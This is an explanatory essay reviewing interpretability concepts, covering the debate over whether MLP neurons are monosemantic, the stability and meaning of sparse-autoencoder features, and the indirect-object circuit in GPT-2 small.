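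Small networks overlap their features when the features are rare and there are too few neurons to give each feature its own. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network that Anthropic's researchers trained to keep track of 400 features with 30 neurons. This shows that networks can overlap features, but not that large language models do so in their MLP layers.

Even so, neurons in language models scored poorly on interpretability. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is "not … a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in the paper's small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that an automated OpenAI project from 2023 counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by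 its most generous measure.

### The reversal of 2026

Nick Cammarata started that OpenAI project and co-wrote *Zoom In*. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he argued that both of the paper's famous examples were misreadings.

In the new interpretation, the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes. *推翻一切！* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, lists fox faces, jets of flame and the pointed fronts of cars at the neuron's positive pole, and round objects such as balls and wheels at its negative pole. Researchers had studied such neurons by generating images to activate them as strongly as possible. The training photographs contained so many cats and dogs that this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur, which made a neuron for a shape look like a neuron for an animal. Cammarata's team kept the procedure closer to the activations that real photographs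 produce, and looked at both poles.

The second example was the car signal that seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons, which *Zoom In* had used to introduce superposition. If the network were storing cars there, some later layer should recover the car signal from the combination, as the readout in the three-feature example does. Cammarata now says that nothing does. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons respond to things that look symmetrical and face the camera squarely, as both cars and dogs can. The withdrawal leaves the toy networks as examples but removes the only natural one that *Zoom In* offered, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind.

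He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In another experiment, which Gao describes, he shrank a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons stayed readable and became more general, although superposition predicts that unrelated features would have to share neurons in such a small layer. One neuron, for curves and loops, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

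This is good evidence, because the experiment could have had the opposite result. But the squeezed layer was an early one, where curves and edges occur together in almost every photograph, and features that often occur together interfere more when they overlap. A late layer with many features for rare objects would be a harder test.

The central figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. These percentages are for poles, and each neuron has two. If 10% of poles fail the test and no two belong to the same neuron, 20% of neurons have a pole that fails. Even a neuron whose poles both pass may have two jobs, one per pole.

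"One job" also needs a careful definition. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related things during training. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes the mixture understandable, but some chain of reasonable steps connects almost any two things. Gao's account of the idea includes a chain from rapeseed flowers, through yellow and round things, to dogs in a flower field and broccoli. If every such chain counts as one job, the 90% figure is hard to refute. A stricter test is whether a short description predicts when the neuron will fire.

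### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata's colleagues ran that test in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The researchers gave an agent's written description of a neuron to a second model, which used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

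Random text is an easy comparison, since most of it is unrelated to any given description. Two further tests were more demanding. In one, the researchers ablated a neuron, which raised the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token), and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description alone. When the neuron was strongly active, the guesses reversed 73% of the reversible increase in loss. In the other, they used the descriptions to write new text, and the neurons fired more strongly on it than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

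They also tested how much weak activations matter. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports describing a neuron by its strongest activations, which might otherwise look like cherry-picking. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

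They counted a neuron's jobs by tracing which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later ones used the result, then grouping firings with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others in causal effect, although the researchers say that some are genuinely polysemantic. Sorting the triggering texts by meaning instead can give a different count. *NeuronScope* (2026), which splits these texts into semantic clusters, gives the example of a neuron with one cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions.

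### What triggers a neuron and what it writes

A neuron has an input side and an output side, and the two can suggest different jobs. Its weights g and u determine when it activates. What it then adds to the residual stream is

contribution = activation × w

where w is a vector that training has fixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" for this reason.

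*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that activates on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is John the Ripper, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases, although it is plainly polysemantic when judged by its triggers. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John".

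To read such output vectors, the researchers used the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to find which concepts a model represents partway through its layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The architecture guarantees part of the result, because w never changes and so a neuron can't add "John" to one text and a quite different vector to the next. The informative part of the finding is that w itself stands for one thing, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

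The 1% figure is uncertain because of the lens's limits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that an improved version brings out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so the original must miss some concepts. The count leaves out any second concept that the lens misses.

When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable, which the argument from superposition had made seem unlikely.

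### Larger models use a smaller share and more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

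| Dense family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A small part of the increase may come from how it is measured, because larger models have a lower loss and a tolerance of 2.9% is therefore smaller in absolute terms. Even so, nobody can examine 286,000 neurons to understand one token. The finding is stronger evidence against the idea that a few units produce the model's output than against the idea that each unit has one function, since a hundred thousand neurons with one clear function each would produce the same numbers.

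inneratom-ai also found that the headline figure for the Goodfire model leaves something out. Besides the experts that the router selects, the model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If one counts its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%, which is still low.

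The group also checked how much of the expert neurons' apparent selectivity comes from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. A neuron that receives a narrow range of text will seem specialized. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

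### Thresholds and texts

Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% figure depends on the choice of thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activations makes its job look broader. Some of its "unrelated jobs" turned out to be cases where "boat" came next, which a tool that examined only the preceding text had missed. Cammarata advises treating any single cleanliness score as a rough guide, which seems right.

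The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most useful where models behave unexpectedly, so descriptions should be tested on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. A description that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary web text might fail on malicious prompts, which are the ones that matter for safety.

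### Neurons compared with other directions

A capable enough agent might find a plausible description for any direction. To control for this, Tigges and colleagues put a set of random directions through the same procedure. The 95% and 73% they report are scores for neurons, and only the gap between neurons and random directions is evidence about whether the neuron axes are special.

Random axes provide a baseline for sparsity. If the 4,096 activations on one token are described along randomly rotated axes, the new values will closely follow a bell curve, whatever the original ones were. The strongest 320 will hold only about 38% of the vector's squared length. Losing the other 62% in every layer would probably raise a model's loss by far more than 2.9%, so the Goodfire result is evidence that neuron axes are better than random ones.

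Neurons may still be harder to interpret than learned directions. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three online experiments with 481 people. Participants looked at the images that most strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, then had to recognize the common pattern and pick it out in new images. They consistently did better with the learned directions, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

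These studies have an advantage over the work at Goodfire, because people made the judgements and had to apply them to new images. But they used AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, image classifiers from 2012 to 2015, and Cammarata claims that newer architectures made neurons easier to interpret. He also found, as Gao reports, that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as SAEs, which matters for work on circuits. The human studies are a reason to doubt that neurons are the best axes in every network, but they are only weak evidence against what Goodfire found in recent language models.

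Superposition could also exist mainly outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. For example, if each MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, a 30-layer network has 120 neurons for each dimension of the stream, which all the layers share. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

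### How much of the connotation survives

The case for treating MLP neurons in recent language models as natural parts is stronger than it seemed in 2023. Their axes are sparse, short descriptions predict much of their behaviour, and finding them doesn't require training a second network. Other sets of directions may be equally good candidates.

The claim that a neuron has one job holds only in a weaker form. It is close to true of a neuron's output, partly because the architecture gives each neuron a single vector to add. Whether it is true of the input depends on how many of the weak activations one counts and how readily one merges related triggers. The "John" neuron has at least two jobs if judged by when it fires, but only one if judged by what it adds. A developer who wants to detect a topic needs to know when the neuron fires, while one who wants to predict what ablation will remove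 needs to know what it adds.

The word "neuron" also suggests that each job belongs to a single neuron, which is wrong. Models use many neurons for each fact and for predicting a single token. The case for the population view is still strong here, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. The same article quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. This could be true even if 90% of poles have one main job, just as a reader can know most of the words in a language and still be unable to follow an argument written in it.

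## Feature: does a network have a fixed list of parts?

Researchers who gave up on the neuron as the basic part of a network mostly turned to the feature. The word has two older uses. In the first, from statistics and pattern recognition, a feature is an input variable. For example, a bank might use a program to predict which borrowers will repay from their income, age and past defaults. Those three are the features because someone at the bank chose them.

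The other use comes from vision science. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded signals from the frog's optic nerve and found fibres that responded to small, dark, moving objects, much like the flies that frogs eat. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded best to a line or edge at one particular angle. Vision scientists came to call such cells "feature detectors". The feature is something in the world, such as an edge, and the detector is the cell that responds to it. Interpretability researchers often drop the word "detector" and call both the thing detected and its detector features.

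Sparse autoencoders draw partly on the same field. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) notes that Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that sparse coding could explain how some cells in the visual cortex respond. Like Barlow's proposal, sparse coding uses few active cells for each scene.

### Vehicle and content

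Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend a distinction that is standard in the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the thing inside the system that does the representing. The content is what it represents. The word "Paris" is a vehicle with five letters, and its content is a city with about two million people. "Feature" can mean either, and it has at least five senses in current use:

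| Sense | Example | Vehicle or content |
|---|---|---|
| Property of the input | Being about Texas | Content |
| Neuron | A curve detector in InceptionV1 | Vehicle |
| Direction | The difference between average activations on Californian and Texan prompts | Vehicle |
| Dictionary element, or latent | One entry in an SAE's dictionary | Vehicle, if the network uses it |
| Circuit node | The "Texas" group that Lindsey and colleagues suppressed | Vehicle |

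Writers can easily shift from one sense of "feature" to another within a sentence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. The paper says this suggests that "the model contains many more features than we have found".

The sentence is clearly true if features are contents, since the model has information about boroughs that the SAE has no latent for. If features are vehicles, it means that the network has a separate direction for each missing borough, which doesn't follow. In the example from the paper's footnote, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, so the city wouldn't need its own latent.

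The connotation of "feature", an item on a fixed list of parts, combines five premises:

1. Features are discrete items.
2. There is a definite set of them.
3. They combine by addition.
4. The network itself uses them.
5. The label that a person gives a feature says what it means.

### Days of the week

The best-known challenge to discreteness concerns weekdays. Joshua Engels and colleagues found a cluster of SAE latents in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whose rebuilt activations for the names of the weekdays form a cycle. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite this as an example of the structure that SAEs can pick up. An idealized version puts day k at the point

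(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

with k = 0 for Monday. Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate, about 0.62, so that coordinate alone can't tell them apart. Rotating both axes would give an equally good description. The natural unit here is the whole plane, and "two days later" is two-sevenths of a turn.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) answer this objection in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the strongest recent defence of a definite list. They show that curved shapes can arise from ordinary one-dimensional features whose activations are correlated, even if their directions are unrelated. Suppose each day of the week has its own direction, perpendicular to the other six, and that text about a given day activates that day's feature fully and the features for the days before and after it by half. The seven resulting activations will again lie on a ring. In real data, they found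 small sets of features that recover such shapes for dates and colours.

So a ring is compatible with discrete features. But a list of seven names leaves out the days' order, which a network would need to count forward from Friday. Explaining that ability requires describing the ring, whether or not it consists of seven separate items.

### Feature splitting and the search for canonical units

If a network has a definite set of features, that set should not depend much on the size of the dictionary used to find it. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The smallest had one "San Francisco" latent, where the middle one had two and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes that had no nearby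 counterpart in the smallest.

Leask and colleagues systematically studied the effect of SAE size. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller ones. They mainly tested eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each.

To test completeness, the researchers "stitched" SAEs by adding latents from a larger one to a smaller one and checking whether the smaller one then reconstructed activations more accurately. Adding a latent unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to help, while adding one that closely resembled an existing latent tended to hurt because it duplicated information. They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and counted a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in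 the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new. One responded to "make sure", and its most similar latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

To test whether an SAE's latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on them. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in the original dictionary. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. As a check, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it to pick out the latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so it left much of each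 latent unexplained.

A larger dictionary can contain compounds because the penalty in the SAE's training favours them. Leask and colleagues use the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, and a blue square activates two of them. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a coefficient of 1, the coefficients sum to 2. A single "blue square" latent of length 1, pointing halfway between them, rebuilds the same activation with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training pushes an SAE with room for nine latents towards learning all nine combinations. Finding a "blue square" latent is therefore weak evidence that the network has a "blue square" part.

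These experiments covered two fairly small language models and none of the very large SAEs. They show that the SAEs in question weren't canonical, which is weaker than showing that no canonical set exists. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one does. (Williams and colleagues go further and question whether anyone should expect one.)

### The same data, a different seed

A simpler test of uniqueness is to train the same SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained both SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed that set the initial weights.

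Since the latents come in no particular order, an algorithm paired them to make the average similarity as high as possible. Each latent has two vectors, one that detects it and one that adds it to the rebuilt activation. A latent counted as shared if both vectors led to the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met both conditions. In a larger SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

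Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these "orphans" were quite interpretable, so they aren't all noise. The degree of instability depends partly on the SAE used. An older type gave more stable results, and earlier studies using that type with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2.

The list also depends on how long researchers train the SAE. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one SAE design on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. So a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the list has settled. But more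 data can't be the whole answer, because Paulo and Belrose had trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens.

A better explanation for some of the orphans may be that SAEs trained with different seeds find the same region but represent it with different axes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this in an artificial setting with 100 known features, 20 of which lie in a single plane. When researchers trained with a new seed, the other 80 almost always reappeared, while those in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25. If real orphans are like this, SAEs reproducibly find the plane, as with the weekdays, but not the individual latents.

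### The case for atoms

Peng and colleagues think researchers have misread this evidence. They assume that a model's representation of any text is exactly a sum of at most K "atoms" from a long list. They prove that if texts combine the atoms richly enough, describing every text exactly with a shorter list requires at least 2K items for some texts. Similarly, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save space with the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree standing alone, they would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so they would have as many words as if they had used "tree" and "sidewalk".

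The theorem shows that a list of atoms would be hard to replace if it existed, but not that one exists. So the researchers derived predictions and tested them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The theory predicts that small SAEs recover the atoms most common in their training data and that larger SAEs add rarer ones. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for principal components.

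The most surprising prediction was that broad features that vanish through splitting should come back once the SAE is large enough. The table gives the share of words with each beginning that activated the latent for words starting with "a":

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

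In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the general latent. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many latents per text as the largest did. This suggests much feature splitting comes from forcing SAEs to be too sparse. If so, the argument from compounds like "Einstein" is also weaker.

This is impressive because the theory's risky prediction came true. But embedding models aren't chatbots, and the researchers name residual streams as the next thing to test. The theory also only loosely constrains how much two SAEs should share. It guarantees that the number of recovered atoms grows with the dictionary, though often more slowly than the dictionary does. If the atom at rank i is 1/i² as common as the top one, the guaranteed number grows only as the square root of the dictionary's size. The theory is therefore compatible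 with Paulo and Belrose's report that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents, but this looseness also makes it less convincing.

The two groups report similar percentages, but one reads them as evidence against a definite set and the other as evidence for it. In a space with 768 dimensions, like that of Pythia 160M, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. An overlap of 30% at a threshold of 0.7 is therefore far above chance, so something about the model must be leading different SAEs to the same directions. It is also far below what a fixed list would produce. In both studies, latents that fire often are the most likely to recur. The most natural reading is that networks have a fairly stable core of common features, while the rest of the list depends on the researcher and the method.

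### What a sum can prove

The only evidence on the third premise, that features combine by addition, is how much of the activations an SAE fails to reconstruct. The premise sounds like the safest because the residual stream is itself a running sum, but an SAE describes any activation as a sum, whatever the network is doing. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. The unexplained variance might come from features too rare for the dictionary to include, or from something that isn't a sum of features.

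Even a perfect sum wouldn't settle what the directions are. Suppose that every text that activates "dog" also activates "pet", with strengths d and p. Then

p × **pet** + d × **dog** = (p + d) × **pet** + d × (**dog** − **pet**)

Both sides use two directions to give the same activation, and the corresponding coefficients are positive on the same texts. Peng and colleagues use this identity to argue that when features form a hierarchy, researchers can recover when each one is active, but not its exact direction. This weaker claim is sensible, but it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model, because steering means adding a direction, and adding **dog** is a different intervention from adding **dog** − **pet**.

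### Random networks and working features

A good description of an SAE latent can't show that the network uses the feature described. Heap and colleagues demonstrated this with a control that others had mostly skipped. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. Another model wrote a description of each latent, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the words that activated the latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained networks.

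A random network produces useless text, so nothing in it serves a purpose. But it processes the same word the same way each time, which is enough to give an SAE some tidy latents for single words. When the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise for every token, the scores fell to about chance. Unlike the random networks' latents, those of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words in deeper layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

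Steering provides much better evidence that a network uses a latent. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responds to many kinds of error in computer code, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to a misspelling in ordinary English. When they raised it to three times its usual maximum on a correct program, Claude produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, Claude gave the output the program would have had without the fault, and with a slightly different prompt it rewrote the line correctly. Another latent responds to functions that add numbers. When they turned that one up, Claude reported that a program multiplying 1 by 2 would print 3. The researchers had interpreted these latents from the texts that activate them, and the interpretations correctly predicted the effects of steering.

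Steering a latent to several times its maximum puts the network in a state it never reaches by itself, so it is useful to also try ablation, a gentler test that turns latents off. One experiment used a prompt in which a man says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". Turning latents off one at a time showed that the two with the largest effect on the answer "sad" were one for wanting time alone and one for sadness. Neither steering nor ablation shows that every latent has a function in the network, but together they make it hard to argue that SAEs only find patterns in text.

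### Two kinds of green

The fifth premise is the weakest. In May 2026 Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner, writing in Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates*, described two latents that both looked like "green". Both were active when the researchers asked a Claude model for the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second did nothing. The second fed into later latents for the colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

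Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five look-alike latents, with only one in each group that steered the answer, and had a language model rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right latent first, and random guessing would average 0.5. When given the texts that most activate each latent, which researchers usually use to choose labels, the model scored 0.457, barely better than guessing among these look-alikes. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to. The sample is small, and Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

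Other labels are wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, reproduced the basic findings from Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1 8B, including a coffee latent that works as expected, even in German and Japanese. But in a later layer, a latent automatically labelled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it and asked for a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket". Another latent, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires on a camera's exposure setting.

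Ronge and colleagues looked for such cases and don't estimate how common they are. The coffin example also supports the fourth premise, since the latent's effect on the output matched what activates it and only the label was bad. A label is best treated as a hypothesis, and "responds to 'coff'" is a better hypothesis than the original label.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The weak hypothesis is that networks use directions to represent some or many of their features, and the strong hypothesis is that they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at Google DeepMind, thought the weak hypothesis was well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding more features with SAEs adds little support for the strong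 hypothesis, because SAEs can only find features represented as directions.

The main argument against the strong version is that a system's output can depend on a fact that no item in the system stands for. Smith borrows the idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may choose one move over another because a search through thousands of positions ranked it higher. The choice depends on the relative strength of the moves, but the reasons for it may not be written down anywhere in the program. The London boroughs could be partly like that. A language model might produce their names through many small dispositions, with no borough features for a larger SAE to discover.

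Smith also treats human interpretability as a separate assumption. Programs often contain a counter that tracks how many times a step has run. A network could have a direction for such a counter, and it would count as a part, but nobody would recognize it from the texts that activate it. The strong hypothesis could therefore be true even if most of the labels were useless.

The evidence supports the weak hypothesis. Steering works too specifically, and independent SAEs agree too often, for the directions to be artefacts. The strong hypothesis remains open, though it has more support than it did in 2024. In the discussion below the essay, Smith observed that strong versions seem to predict that a large or well-tuned enough SAE will converge on the true features, and knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The return of the letter "a" in the largest SAEs is some evidence of such convergence.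 Researchers would still need to show the same thing in the residual stream of a large language model, with the overlap between seeds approaching 100% and the unexplained part of the activations approaching zero. Earlier studies found more than 90% overlap for small dictionaries on GPT-2, but the figure for Llama 3 8B was 30%, and the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained.

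## Circuit: do a few connected parts do the work?

One part alone rarely explains a behaviour, so researchers look for several that work together and call them a circuit. The word reached neuroscience through telecommunications. *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (Cobb, 2021) starts with the telegraph systems of the late 1830s, which people soon compared to nerves. In 1863 the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz noted that the same kind of wire can ring a bell or set off a mine, depending on the apparatus at its end, and argued that all nerves likewise carry the same kind of signal. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal objected in 1894 that a fixed grid of telegraph wires can't improve with practice, as a brain can. By 1922 a psychologist was calling for the "wiring diagram" of human vision.

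A wiring diagram shows only what connects to what. The circuit diagrams that engineers drew for early electronics also gave each component a definite function, which suggested that people could work out what a whole circuit does from its structure. Biologists seldom knew enough to draw a circuit diagram until they studied very simple animals. Around 1970 Eric Kandel traced the neurons that make the sea slug *Aplysia* withdraw its gill. According to Cobb, the circuit diagram in Kandel's work became "simultaneously a metaphor, a description and a hypothesis".

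Computer scientists use the word more abstractly, for a graph of simple operations through which values pass from inputs to outputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues borrowed several of their tests from visual neuroscience, but their circuits are subgraphs in the computer scientist's sense, and some compute AND, OR or XOR over visual features.

### A subgraph is easy to find

An engineer designs an electrical circuit for a purpose, insulates its wires so that signals stay on them, and can list its components. A subgraph need not have any of these properties. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets, and each set defines a subgraph. Finding a subgraph is therefore trivial, but it is worth testing whether a particular small one is responsible for a behaviour.

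Authors differ on whether a circuit must be small by definition. Olah and colleagues usually studied circuits with fewer than a dozen features but allowed for much larger ones. They also mentioned a "long tail of smaller connections" to their curve detectors, which they set aside because it didn't seem central. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a *sparse* subgraph, which makes causal sparsity part of the word's definition rather than a connotation. This definition doesn't make any network causally sparse, and it makes the long tail easier to overlook.

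### Who gets the drink

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and compared the network's scores for the right and wrong names. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it had the higher score 99.3% of the time.

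A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and saying the one that remains. To see whether the network does something similar, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They ran the network on a sentence but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what the same head sent on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the preference for "Mary" fell, that head was contributing to it. They then used the same method to find the earlier heads that influenced the ones they had just found. In the order in which the network uses them, the main steps are these:

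1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads arrive at the same information by a longer route, with help from heads that copy each token's identity to the token after it.
2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") collect this information from the second "John" and use it to turn later heads away from that name.
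3. Three name-mover heads, also acting at "to", look back at the names and copy whichever they attend to. Since the S-inhibition heads have turned them away from "John", they mostly copy "Mary".

The circuit has 26 heads. Besides those in the list, it includes two negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and eight backup heads, which take over if researchers remove the name movers.

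The researchers also checked the roles separately. They calculated what a name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position, and the position had the larger effect. The network therefore works partly with pointers to positions, which the three-step recipe for a person doesn't include.

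### Faithful, complete and minimal

To test the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. The score fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, or 87% of the original. They calculated this percentage by dividing one score by the other, without first subtracting the score of a fully ablated network. The averages preserve the sentence's grammar, including the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only had to determine which name.

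A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that do the same job as the ones it includes. To check for this, the researchers tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network, then comparing their scores. The scores stayed similar when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads with one role. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the scores differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original preference.

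The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads they could remove first so that also removing this one would noticeably change the score. All 26 passed, but the test was lenient, since some heads changed the score by only about 1% and the researchers could choose the set that made each head's effect largest.

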